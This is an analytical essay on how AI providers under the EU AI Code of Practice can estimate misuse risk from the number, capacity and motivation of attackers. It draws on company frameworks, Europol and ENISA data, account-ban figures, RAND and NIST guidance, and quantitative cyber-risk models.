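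Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, discusses a related problem in deciding which models have systemic risk under Article 51. Vanschoren wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. It argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model with unremarkable scores on general tests may be dangerous because of its "specific propensities, deployment context, or scale of use". Vanschoren would therefore combine capability tests with safety benchmarks, which check directly whether a model produces harmful output.

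Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the tiers in Measure 4.1. One of Vanschoren's examples is a model with modest general scores that could still facilitate cyberattacks, but a cyber tier based on practice intrusions should identify such a model. The point about context and scale does apply, but safety benchmarks can't fully address it because they too test only the model. Vanschoren accepts that benchmarks aren't sufficient and also recommends having experts attack the model and monitoring it after release.

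### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 lets a provider do less for a model that resembles an earlier "safe reference model". The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full process. The provider must also know it well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

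- the provider foresees no materially different scenario for it;
- it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- no other known difference would materially increase the risk.

The provider then doesn't need external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report.

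These conditions compare two models, so they work less well when the misusers change. Suppose Tern 2 is no more capable than Tern, but more ransomware groups are now active. They could misuse either model, so the two may not differ in a way that would rule out the exemption. The condition on the earlier model is a better safeguard. If the new groups give the company reason to doubt that Tern's own risks are acceptable, Tern can no longer serve as a reference model. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped for Tern 2.

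If Tern 2 costs a tenth as much to run, a gang could afford many more attempts, even though the model scores the same on every test. The company should also treat the lower running cost as a difference that may increase the risk, because Appendix 1.3 lists scalability as a source of systemic risk.

### What goes into the Model Report

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time it places the model on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report. The full report has to include:

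- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model;
- the results of risk modelling and the estimates, including a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
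- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for not using any.

None of these items mentions the number or motivation of misusers, but the first two are natural places to discuss them. Tern's company could write that its justification assumes no more than 30 ransomware groups will try to use the model in a year. If it later found that 60 had tried, it would have to update the report under Measure 7.6, because one of its stated conditions had come about. A precise assumption is therefore much more useful to the AI Office than a vague one, but it also creates more work for the company, so the company has a reason to be vague.

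### What three signatories have published

The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories need to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. If a public document leaves out misusers, the confidential version may still cover them.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, partly as its public summary under the Code. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, assesses the company's models under the company's own policy and leaves further legal requirements to separate documents, so it is not a substitute for a Model Report.

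| Company | Misusers described | How many there are, or how often they try |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Small organisations for cyberattacks; novices and experts for CBRN | No figure or method |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN; nobody in particular in the cyber threshold | May consider past attempts at misuse |
| Anthropic | Individuals or small groups with limited resources; moderately resourced teams, some with expert support | No figure in the summary of findings |

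All three companies describe misusers, mostly by their skills or resources. They say much less about motivation, and none of the thresholds distinguishes a misuser who wants money from one who wants to kill people.

OpenAI defines its capability tiers partly by who could misuse a model. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The second cyber tier covers models that remove the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up their attacks. This is a reasonable way to include misusers' capacity in a capability tier, but the tier does not depend on how many such organisations exist. OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, does require the company to evaluate how likely severe harm is in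 deployment, and that evaluation could take the number of potential misusers into account.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A per-incident threshold captures a major attack better than thousands of smaller crimes, although OpenAI's definition isn't limited to such incidents. The public framework also sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is easier to address through monitoring after release. That may be right, but Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks. Where the Code requires external evaluators, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

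Google comes closest to considering the number and motivation of misusers. Once a model reaches one of Google's misuse thresholds, the company may consider how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. The safeguards should be stronger or weaker depending on the number of attempts. However, Google considers this evidence only after a model reaches a threshold, and it deems a model that reaches none acceptable. Google may also consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little risk. This is logical for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, each could use a competitor's weak safeguards to justify its own.

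Anthropic avoids part of that problem by assessing both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. In February it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones low "but with substantial uncertainty". In May it revised its threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the danger it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026).

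The most noticeable omission from Anthropic's policy is cyber offence, which isn't one of its four threat models. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also found no cyber chapter, rating or threshold in the later report, even though cyber concerns had driven more of the changes than anything else. Anthropic can leave cyber out of its policy because the policy is voluntary, but as a signatory it must still define cyber tiers in the Framework it gives the AI Office.

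## How many people might misuse a model, how capable are they and what do they want?

In the Tern example, the company assumed that no more than 30 ransomware groups would try to use its model in a year. To defend that figure, it has to explain what counts as a group, which groups could use the model and how it knows about them. The Code lists number, capacity and motivation but doesn't define them, so a provider has to write its own definitions and find evidence for each.

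### Defining the three factors

Number means how many people or groups can access the model and might want to use it to cause a particular harm. The most useful unit to count is the person or group that decides to attack. A ransomware gang of 12 people who choose their victims together counts as one, but 12 strangers who each want to poison somebody count as 12. The count also needs a time period. Access depends on how the provider releases the model. Anyone who can open, borrow or buy an account can use a hosted model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight one.

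Capacity is the skill, money, time, equipment and organisation these people already have. A provider can express most of this in ordinary units, such as years of relevant training, euros and months. It should measure capacity without the model's help, because its tests already measure how much the model adds, and including that help here would count it twice.

Motivation covers both the wish to cause a given harm and how far cost, law and fear of retaliation restrain that wish. It has no natural unit, but behaviour gives some clues, such as how much people spend on an attempt and whether they come back after a ban. Motivation also varies by harm. A gang that wants to lock a hospital's files may have no wish to kill its patients. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, lists "willingness" separately from motivation.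 This distinction is helpful because many people have a reason to rob a bank but would never do it.

### Terrorism statistics

The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) from Europol, the EU's police agency, has the best public figures on people in the EU who want to kill for a cause. Ten member states reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025. Attackers completed 22 of them, killing six people, while 20 were foiled and three failed. The total was down from 58 attacks in 2024, of which 34 were completed. Arrests rose from 426 in 2023 to 449 in 2024 and 486 in 2025.

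The number of arrests is a poor estimate of how many people might misuse a model to kill. Of the 486 people arrested, police suspected only 96 of preparing or committing an attack, according to a sum of Europol's categories. They suspected most of the others of offences such as spreading propaganda, belonging to a terrorist organisation or financing one. The total also leaves out ongoing investigations, which outnumber the arrests, and violent extremism that national authorities don't class as terrorism. Countries may classify such cases differently. Italy reported 11 of the 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks, which may reflect its classification as well as how active Italian anarchists are.

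Most of these attackers had little capability. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. Of the people arrested, 130 were 18 or younger, and the youngest was 12. But police may find it easier to catch people who are careless or inexperienced. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure, and their internet searches for instructions gave them away. If they had put the same questions to a model running on their own computer, they might not have left that trace.

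Europol describes a growing number of people who want violence for its own sake or hope to speed up the collapse of society. Many come from online communities such as The Com, a loose network in which some members carry out ransomware attacks, some extort children and others commit stabbings or arson. Status within the network is often a key motive. The Com matters to providers because it brings people with computer skills into contact with people who want to hurt others.

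Europol also reports that hostile actors use proxies who may not know the strategic purpose of their actions. A provider that looked only at the person typing the prompts could therefore misjudge the motive. In Europol's examples, terrorists and violent extremists have used AI mainly for propaganda and recruitment, but also for preliminary research before attacks. Europol gives no figure for how many have done so.

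### Records of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are much more common than terrorist attacks, so there is more data on them, but most of it counts incidents rather than attackers. The 2025 threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers nearly 4,900 verified incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 (Paganini, 2025, *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*). ENISA classed 7.2% of them as espionage and identified 46 state-aligned "intrusion sets", clusters of activity that analysts attribute to the same actor. If those 46 were behind all the espionage, each carried out seven or eight recorded operations on average, and a provider that counted each espionage incident as a separate attacker would overestimate the number of attackers several times over.

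ENISA published its next annual report in September 2026. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists growing misuse of AI systems among the threats to EU companies, alongside ransomware, phishing and attacks through suppliers. ENISA (2026) warns that some of the sources it refers to, such as criminal forums and data leak sites, can vanish when their operators delete them or police intervene. Leak sites may also leave out victims who pay quickly, because ransomware gangs use the sites to pressure those who haven't paid.

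Some databases also record who was probably responsible for state-backed attacks. EuRepoC (2026), which maintains one, found that over 69% of the operations attributed to actors of Russian origin in 2025 included some disruption. That suggests many of these attackers want to do damage as well as gather information. The average intensity of incidents within the EU fell that year, but EuRepoC doesn't think attackers had become less ambitious, since defenders had stopped a severe attack on the Polish energy grid before it could show up in the statistics. For a provider, that failed attack is useful evidence of attackers' capacity and motivation, even though it did little harm.

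There is much less historical data on weapons of mass harm. NIST notes that little data exists on past chemical and biological attacks, which makes it hard to estimate the risk that exists without AI. A provider can learn from individual cases what kinds of people have attempted such attacks, but a handful of cases over several decades is too few to calculate a reliable annual rate.

### Counts of banned accounts

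AI companies have the most direct evidence of misuse because they can see what people ask their models to do. The biggest numbers they publish are the easiest to misread. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported in its January 2026 update for the previous six months.

The number of bans can grow eightfold without misuse growing as much, because bans also cover people who broke the terms of service or used the product from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason, and it may also have changed how it detects violations. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, and in its August 2025 update it reported 690,000 for the next six months. That drop is weak evidence that more than a third of misusers had given up. Some bans are also mistakes. Users filed 398,000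 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

The number of accounts can overstate or understate the number of people misusing a model. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that were used for a single influence campaign and accessed ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Counting accounts would treat a group that opened 50 accounts as 50 misusers, and ten people sharing one account as a single misuser.

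A count of groups is closer to what a provider needs. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and influence operations. This number is probably far too low as an estimate of all such groups, for several reasons:

- Misusers can divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages, so each company may see only harmless-looking pieces.
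- Companies sometimes need a tip from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a scam network in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp.
- Banned people come back. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a probably Russian influence operation had returned.
- When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer has no record of what they ask.

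Companies could estimate how many groups they miss by comparing lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one company has found 40 groups, another has found 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100, so 42 groups are on neither list. The method assumes that the companies found their groups independently. If they share tips, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate would also leave out groups that use only open-weight models.

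Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) provide the most detailed public data on capacity in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, though for a much smaller set of accounts. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each one from 0 to 100 based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

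This suggests that misusers were getting more dangerous help, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample even of the misusers Anthropic caught. The score isn't a reliable measure of motivation either because, by design, an inexperienced user who creates a dangerous program by accident can still score highly.

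### From lone novice to state service

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known scale of attacker capacity in AI security. It describes five classes of attackers who might try to steal a model. The left-hand column below is an interpretation that matches RAND's classes to types of misuser.

| Type of misuser | Closest RAND class | What that class can draw on |
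|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | None | Less than RAND's lowest class |
| Skilled hobbyist | Amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| Lone professional | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person with some infrastructure, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| Organised criminal group | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
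| State service on a routine operation | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| State service on a top priority | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

The Code defines only one of these levels, the team of ten professionals. Its glossary calls them "non-state external threats" and assumes they already have major infrastructure for attacks but no access to the target. This definition is almost the same as RAND's third class, with euros in place of dollars. Samwald and colleagues cite RAND's report elsewhere as guidance on security.

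The Code uses the definition only for theft. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory must say which attackers its security is meant to keep out, including this group, insiders and any others it expects. Most people who misuse a model don't need to break in, because they can open an account. NIST calls breaking in "unauthorised access" and misuse through an account "unauthorised use". A company could keep ten professional hackers away from its model's weights and still have thousands of customers who use the model for fraud.

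A provider could still use RAND's scale to describe misusers in cyber scenarios, but the steps between its classes are uneven. The budget grows tenfold from the first class to the second and a hundredfold from the second to the third. A model that lets a lone professional do the work of a criminal syndicate therefore gives much more help than one that lets a hobbyist do the work of a lone professional, even though each moves somebody up one class.

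The scale also works badly outside cybersecurity. A virologist with a doctorate and no knowledge of hacking would fall below RAND's lowest class, but could be among the most dangerous people in a scenario involving pathogens. Misusers can also buy some of the capacity they lack. Europol warns that terrorists could use services sold by criminals, and NIST mentions groups that sell ready-made exploits or access to networks they have already broken into.

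### What the US guidance adds

NIST's voluntary guidance, a second draft from January 2025, covers much the same ground as point 9 of the Code's list but gives more detailed instructions. Before training a model, a developer following it writes "threat profiles", each describing the misuser, the chain of tasks they have to complete, the tasks the model could help with and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat, considering the misusers' motivation, willingness, capacity and number, and compares the result with what they could do using existing tools.

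For chemical and biological weapons, the draft separates states from non-state actors and suggests three profiles for non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with limited expertise. Developers can then assess each profile's scientific experience, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models, including the ability to get round safeguards and retrain a model on private data. These profiles suit biology better than RAND's scale does because they separate the trained scientist from the organised group, and each can be strong in different ways.

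For cyberattacks, the draft suggests grouping misusers by motivation and sophistication. Two criminals may both want money, but one steals trade secrets and the other demands ransoms. It also describes three ways a model can increase harm:

- **Automation** lets each attacker make more attempts.
- **Attainment** makes each attempt more likely to succeed.
- **Accessibility** lets more people attempt the attack.

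In an example from NIST, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes only 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 25% more of them in the same time. The actual increase could be smaller, since the remaining targets may be harder to break into, or larger, since quicker attacks may appeal to more people. Because what attackers can do can also affect how many people want to attack, a provider can't always estimate the number, capability and aims of attackers separately.

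The draft also recommends that developers compare their past predictions with what happened after similar models came out. This is probably its most useful suggestion for estimating how many people might misuse a model, although it gives no method for making a first estimate. It suggests that developers work with government agencies, which may have better information about who might attempt an attack.

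### Do the most capable people want to cause mass harm?

A common reassurance is that the people most able to cause mass harm seldom want to, and there are good reasons to believe it. Making a biological weapon takes years of training, and people who complete that training usually have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice. States have the most capacity but have to fear retaliation. Criminal gangs generally want victims who can pay. Europol points out that even terrorists don't always aim for as many deaths as possible. The left-wing and anarchist attacks of 2025 mainly targeted buildings and vehicles, with no reported victims.

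Expertise doesn't rule out the wish to kill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a lot of money, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist in the army's biodefence programme. Such cases are too few to show what proportion of experts would do the same.

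The restraint of people who can already carry out an attack is less reassuring when a model makes more people capable, because the newly capable people are a different group. Suppose 30,000 people could carry out a certain attack unaided, and one in a million of them would want to. The expected number of willing and able attackers is 0.03, so there are probably none. Now suppose a model makes the attack possible for another three million people. If they are just as unlikely to want it, the expected number rises to about three. If they are ten times as likely, it rises to about 30. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a provider needs evidence about the newly capable people and can infer little about them from the restraint of trained virologists.

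Some people who want to cause mass harm lack the means. In October 2025, Italian police arrested a 16-year-old who, according to Europol, had glorified mass-casualty attacks. An earlier search had found knives and axes. How much a model would increase the danger from attackers like this depends on why they use simple weapons. Europol thinks they may sometimes do so because they lack skills or support, in which case a model that supplied the skills could make them far more dangerous. The model would change much less if they prefer a knife because it is quick, reliable and frightening enough for their purpose. Each explanation is probably true of some attackers, and the arrest figures don't distinguish between them.

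NIST also points out that a model can't directly provide a laboratory, equipment or materials, although it might suggest substitutes or help somebody get round controls. In the example above, many of the three million people would get no further than a plan. The reassurance is therefore stronger for attacks that need a lot of physical work than for cyberattacks, where a model can carry out more of the steps itself.

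Models might also affect motivation directly. NIST lists several reasons people don't attempt chemical or biological attacks, including never having thought of it, expecting it to be too difficult and fearing that investigators will identify them. A model could make the task look manageable. It could also reduce the need for collaborators, who might object or go to the police. But someone who knows that a company monitors its model may be more afraid of getting caught. NIST doesn't estimate how large these effects are, so a provider has little basis for assuming that motivation will stay the same as capacity rises.

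Some evidence from cybersecurity suggests that a misuser's own skill is becoming less important. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts and found that technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also saw more people with low or moderate skills using models inside networks they had broken into. But everyone in the study had already tried to misuse a model, so the data can't show whether skilled people in general are less likely to try.

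The argument changes less for states, because a well-funded intelligence service could already carry out many of these attacks, and a model that helps it work faster doesn't remove the threat of retaliation. A provider can rely more on that threat to restrain a state that expects to be identified than one that can act through proxies and deny responsibility.

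## How can number, capacity and motivation be combined into an estimate of risk?

Samwald and colleagues don't give providers a formula for estimating risk, and no agreed method exists elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to combine tests, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies in a model that helps people decide. A provider can still learn a good deal from simple multiplication.

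### A formula for added harm

For each group of misusers, the provider estimates four quantities:

- **N**, the number of actors in the group;
- **m**, the number of attempts each actor makes in a year;
- **p**, the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- **s**, the harm from each success.

Multiplying the four gives the group's expected harm per year, meaning the average over many possible versions of that year. A prime mark (′) shows the value once the model is available. The harm the model adds is the difference, summed over all groups:

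Added harm = Σ N(m′p′s′ − mps)

Capacity mainly affects p, but it also affects s because skilled people can attack bigger targets. Motivation affects how many people try, how often they try and how much harm they aim for. N also includes people who would attack only with the model's help. For them, m is set to zero, so that all the harm they do counts as added.

The figures in this example are imaginary. The state teams attack large companies, the crews extort small firms, and the novices send strangers messages demanding a fake €20 parcel fee.

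| Group | Actors | Attempts per actor | Chance of success, without and with the model | Harm per success | Added successes | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State teams | 10 | 5 | 40%, 44% | €100 million | 2 | €200 million |
| Criminal crews | 500 | 100 | 5%, 10% | €40,000 | 2,500 | €100 million |
| Novices | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01%, 0.5% | €20 | 490,000 | €9.8 million |

The crews, for example, together make 50,000 attempts a year, of which 2,500 succeed without the model and 5,000 succeed with it. The extra 2,500 successes cost €40,000 each, or €100 million a year.

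Crews and novices account for all but two of the 492,502 added successes, but the state teams cause almost two-thirds of the added harm. The novices' success rate rises fiftyfold and the state teams' rises by only a tenth, so a provider that ranked the groups only by how much they improved would reverse their order by added harm.

This ranking can change quickly. Suppose the model also sends the messages, so that each novice makes 10,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000. The novices now succeed five million times, and their added harm reaches about €100 million, the same as the crews'. A test of how convincing the model's messages are wouldn't detect this increase, because the chance of success per message hasn't changed. But a billion messages is more than two for every person in the EU, and people may stop believing the claim about a parcel. The provider would then have to use a lower p′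 in its estimate as m′ rises.

The largest item in the table, the added harm from state teams, is also the hardest to check. In 50 attempts, these teams succeed 20 times without the model and 22 times with it, but luck alone could easily change the total by three or four in any year. If the true success rate with the model were 42% instead of 44%, the added harm would be €100 million instead of €200 million, and nobody could detect the difference from the attacks alone.

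Unlike a capability tier, the formula reflects the number of misusers. If the number of crews doubles, their added harm doubles to €200 million, assuming the new crews are as skilled as the old ones and there are enough victims for all of them.

### Added compared with what?

Marginal risk is the harm that remains after subtracting what would have happened anyway. Its size depends on the baseline, which is what the provider assumes misusers could do without the model.

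Published studies use different baselines. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, assume no further improvement in AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and with proprietary models, and treats its added risk as minimal if the same capabilities are already cheap and accessible. It also warns that a comparison made on the day of release doesn't establish how much harm the model could do later.

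The choice of baseline can matter more than any test result. Suppose a rival's model already raises the crews' success rate from 5% to 9%. Compared with a world without either model, the new model adds €100 million of harm. Compared with today's market, it raises the rate by only one percentage point and adds €20 million. The rival could argue that its model adds nothing, because the crews would switch to the new one without it. Both calculations are correct, but together they leave out €80 million of the €100 million in harm.

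Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, think it is wrong to compare a new frontier model with every model already available, because some of those are widespread, poorly protected and able to cause significant harm. They call such comparisons a "slippery slope", on which developers come to accept steadily more dangerous models.

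Total risk can rise in this way even if every company honestly reports that its model is no worse than the last. If each release adds 5% to the expected harm, which a company might call negligible, ten releases add 63%. Risk can also rise when the models are equal. Suppose a misuser has a 10% chance of getting past any one model's safeguards. With ten such models, the chance of getting past at least one is 65%, provided that failing with one doesn't make failure with the others more likely.

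A provider should therefore calculate the added harm twice, once against a fixed baseline from before such models existed and once against what is already on the market today. The first calculation shows how much risk has built up, and the second shows how much harm the provider could prevent by holding its model back. The Code doesn't prescribe either baseline.

Even a fixed baseline is uncertain. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to cross commonly cited damage thresholds, but would be hard to detect with estimates this rough.

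### What if defenders use the same model?

The example so far gives the model only to attackers. Point 9 of the Code's list of risk sources also mentions the offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it refers to how much each side has to invest to win. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that it can also refer to the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an attack. Lohn considers it more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance, and thinks asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful. The shift is also the relevant quantity for the formula, which measures a change.

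Defenders' use of the model affects the values with a prime mark. The crews' 10% success rate assumed that their victims' defences stayed the same. If the victims use the model to repair their software and the rate reaches only 7%, the crews' added harm falls from €100 million to €40 million a year. If the rate drops to 4%, below where it started, the model reduces the harm from crews by €20 million a year. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) makes a similar comparison without formulas. It studies how AI changes each step of an attack, then how it changes defence, and then which side gains more.

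When attackers and defenders improve equally, the effects don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently has the same probability of finding any given flaw. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Flaws that attackers find and defenders miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |

A better model helps attackers at first, because many flaws remain to be found, and helps defenders later, because defenders have by then found nearly all the flaws. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this general pattern in 2019. If both sides use the same model, they may also find the same flaws, which would help defenders further. Halstead and Righetti think this is possible but uncertain, since people use different models and prompt them differently.

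After a flaw is found, fixing it on every computer also takes time. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took more than about 100 days to install a security update. They think updates spread faster now, but they also think AI will probably speed up the writing of attacks and repairs more than the installation of repairs. They therefore expect a model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws to increase the risk from computer worms for two weeks to three months. Defenders might start to benefit after six to twelve months, as companies release new software already checked with AI. A provider that calculated only a yearly average could miss the higher risk in the first few months.

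The balance also differs between victims, so it makes sense to use separate values of p′ for well-defended and badly defended targets. In biology, the balance may be worse for all targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in this field and that AI could increase it.

### Published models of misuse

The most detailed published work comes from SaferAI, a French research organisation. An early study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), broke a cyberattack on a large company into six parts, from the number of actors and attempts to the damage caused.

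Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to leading states that spy on governments. For each, they estimated the four quantities in the formula above, but also let the number of actors change with AI. They kept actors and attempts separate because AI can draw in new attackers as well as let existing ones work faster.

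Their ransomware scenario has ten criminal groups of about ten people each, who attack small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, each group makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total expected damage is $102 million a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as 65% for moving through the victim's network and 90% for collecting its data. Since all the steps have to succeed, a model that slightly improves the chance of completing each one can raise the overall chance a lot.

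Murray and colleagues checked these figures against other evidence. The figures imply that each gang member earns perhaps $150,000 a year, and that ransomware gangs worldwide collect about $600 million in ransoms, compared with $813 million recorded for 2024. Two wrong inputs could still cancel out, but a very large error would probably have shown up.

To add AI, the team used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. A model's score on a cybersecurity test affects the number of actors, their attempts, the damage and the chance of completing each step, given that the attackers completed the previous one. Experts supplied the numbers by answering questions such as how likely a gang would be to get into a network if a given test task were the hardest one its AI could solve. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range,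 and could revise their answers after discussing them. A computer then drew random values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

Only nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the team asked a language model to simulate five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. So the method is least reliable for quantities such as the number of misusers.

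With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. It fell for espionage by leading states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but this may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. None of the four quantities consistently contributed most to the changes, and attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any scenario. In the original ransomware scenario, the most likely number of groups rose only from 10 to 12, but the 90% range ran from about 4 to 58.

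Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could use everything the AI was capable of. As safeguards improve, they suggest correcting the second problem by multiplying by the chance that a misuser gets past the safeguards. Their results also no longer describe current AI, because models became much better at writing exploits in 2026.

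Halstead and Righetti's model is closer to the Code's wording. It covers worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, and specifically those that destroy or lock data. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, it multiplies three things:

- **capability**, the chance that actors in the class could launch such a worm if they wanted to;
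- **willingness**, the chance that at least one of them would launch it if able;
- **damages**, the economic cost of the attack.

Multiplying a class's capability by its willingness gives the chance of an attack from that class. The classes' chances can't be added, because more than one class might attack in the same year. If one class has a 10% chance of attacking and another 20%, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%.

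The number of actors appears only indirectly, as part of willingness, and Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that estimating it separately might have been better. Their survey put the number of individual professional hackers at between 10,000 and 100,000. If each hacker independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being willing to release a worm, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 63% at the low end and almost 100% at the high end. A respondent who had the wrong number in mind could therefore misjudge willingness badly.

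In one survey, cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, estimated what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the powerful exploits needed for a major computer worm. They were told to assume an open-weight model without safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without the new capability. The median superforecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. The three-factor model implied roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of added damage a year from the first major worm. The respondents disagreed a lot about which attackers would be responsible, and there were never more than 21 of them.

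### Do rare catastrophes make averages useless?

An expected value can obscure the outcome that matters most. A certain loss of €100 million every year and a 1% chance each year of losing €10 billion have the same expected value, but a country can plan for the certain loss much more easily.

The average may also depend almost entirely on events that have never happened. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that worms would cause between $100 million and $1 billion of damage in 2026 without better AI, and a 0.095% chance that they would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The more likely range contributes at most $200 million to the average. The extreme range contributes at least $950 million, although it is about 200 times less likely. Lowering the 0.095% to 0.01% would seem like a very small change of opinion, but it would sharply reduce the average.

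This is a good reason not to rely on the average alone. It is a weaker objection to estimating risk with numbers, because a provider can also report the chance that harm will exceed certain levels, such as €100 million, €1 billion and €10 billion. Murray and colleagues think decision-makers may prefer this, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Reporting these chances also fits the AI Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, which doesn't have to mean their product.

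Averages work better for frequent harms than for rare ones. The crews in the example succeed thousands of times a year, so the total harm they cause is unlikely to be far from the average if the inputs are right. For a pathogen that could spread around the world, the chance of exceeding a given death toll would be much more informative than the average.

### Are the inputs just guesses?

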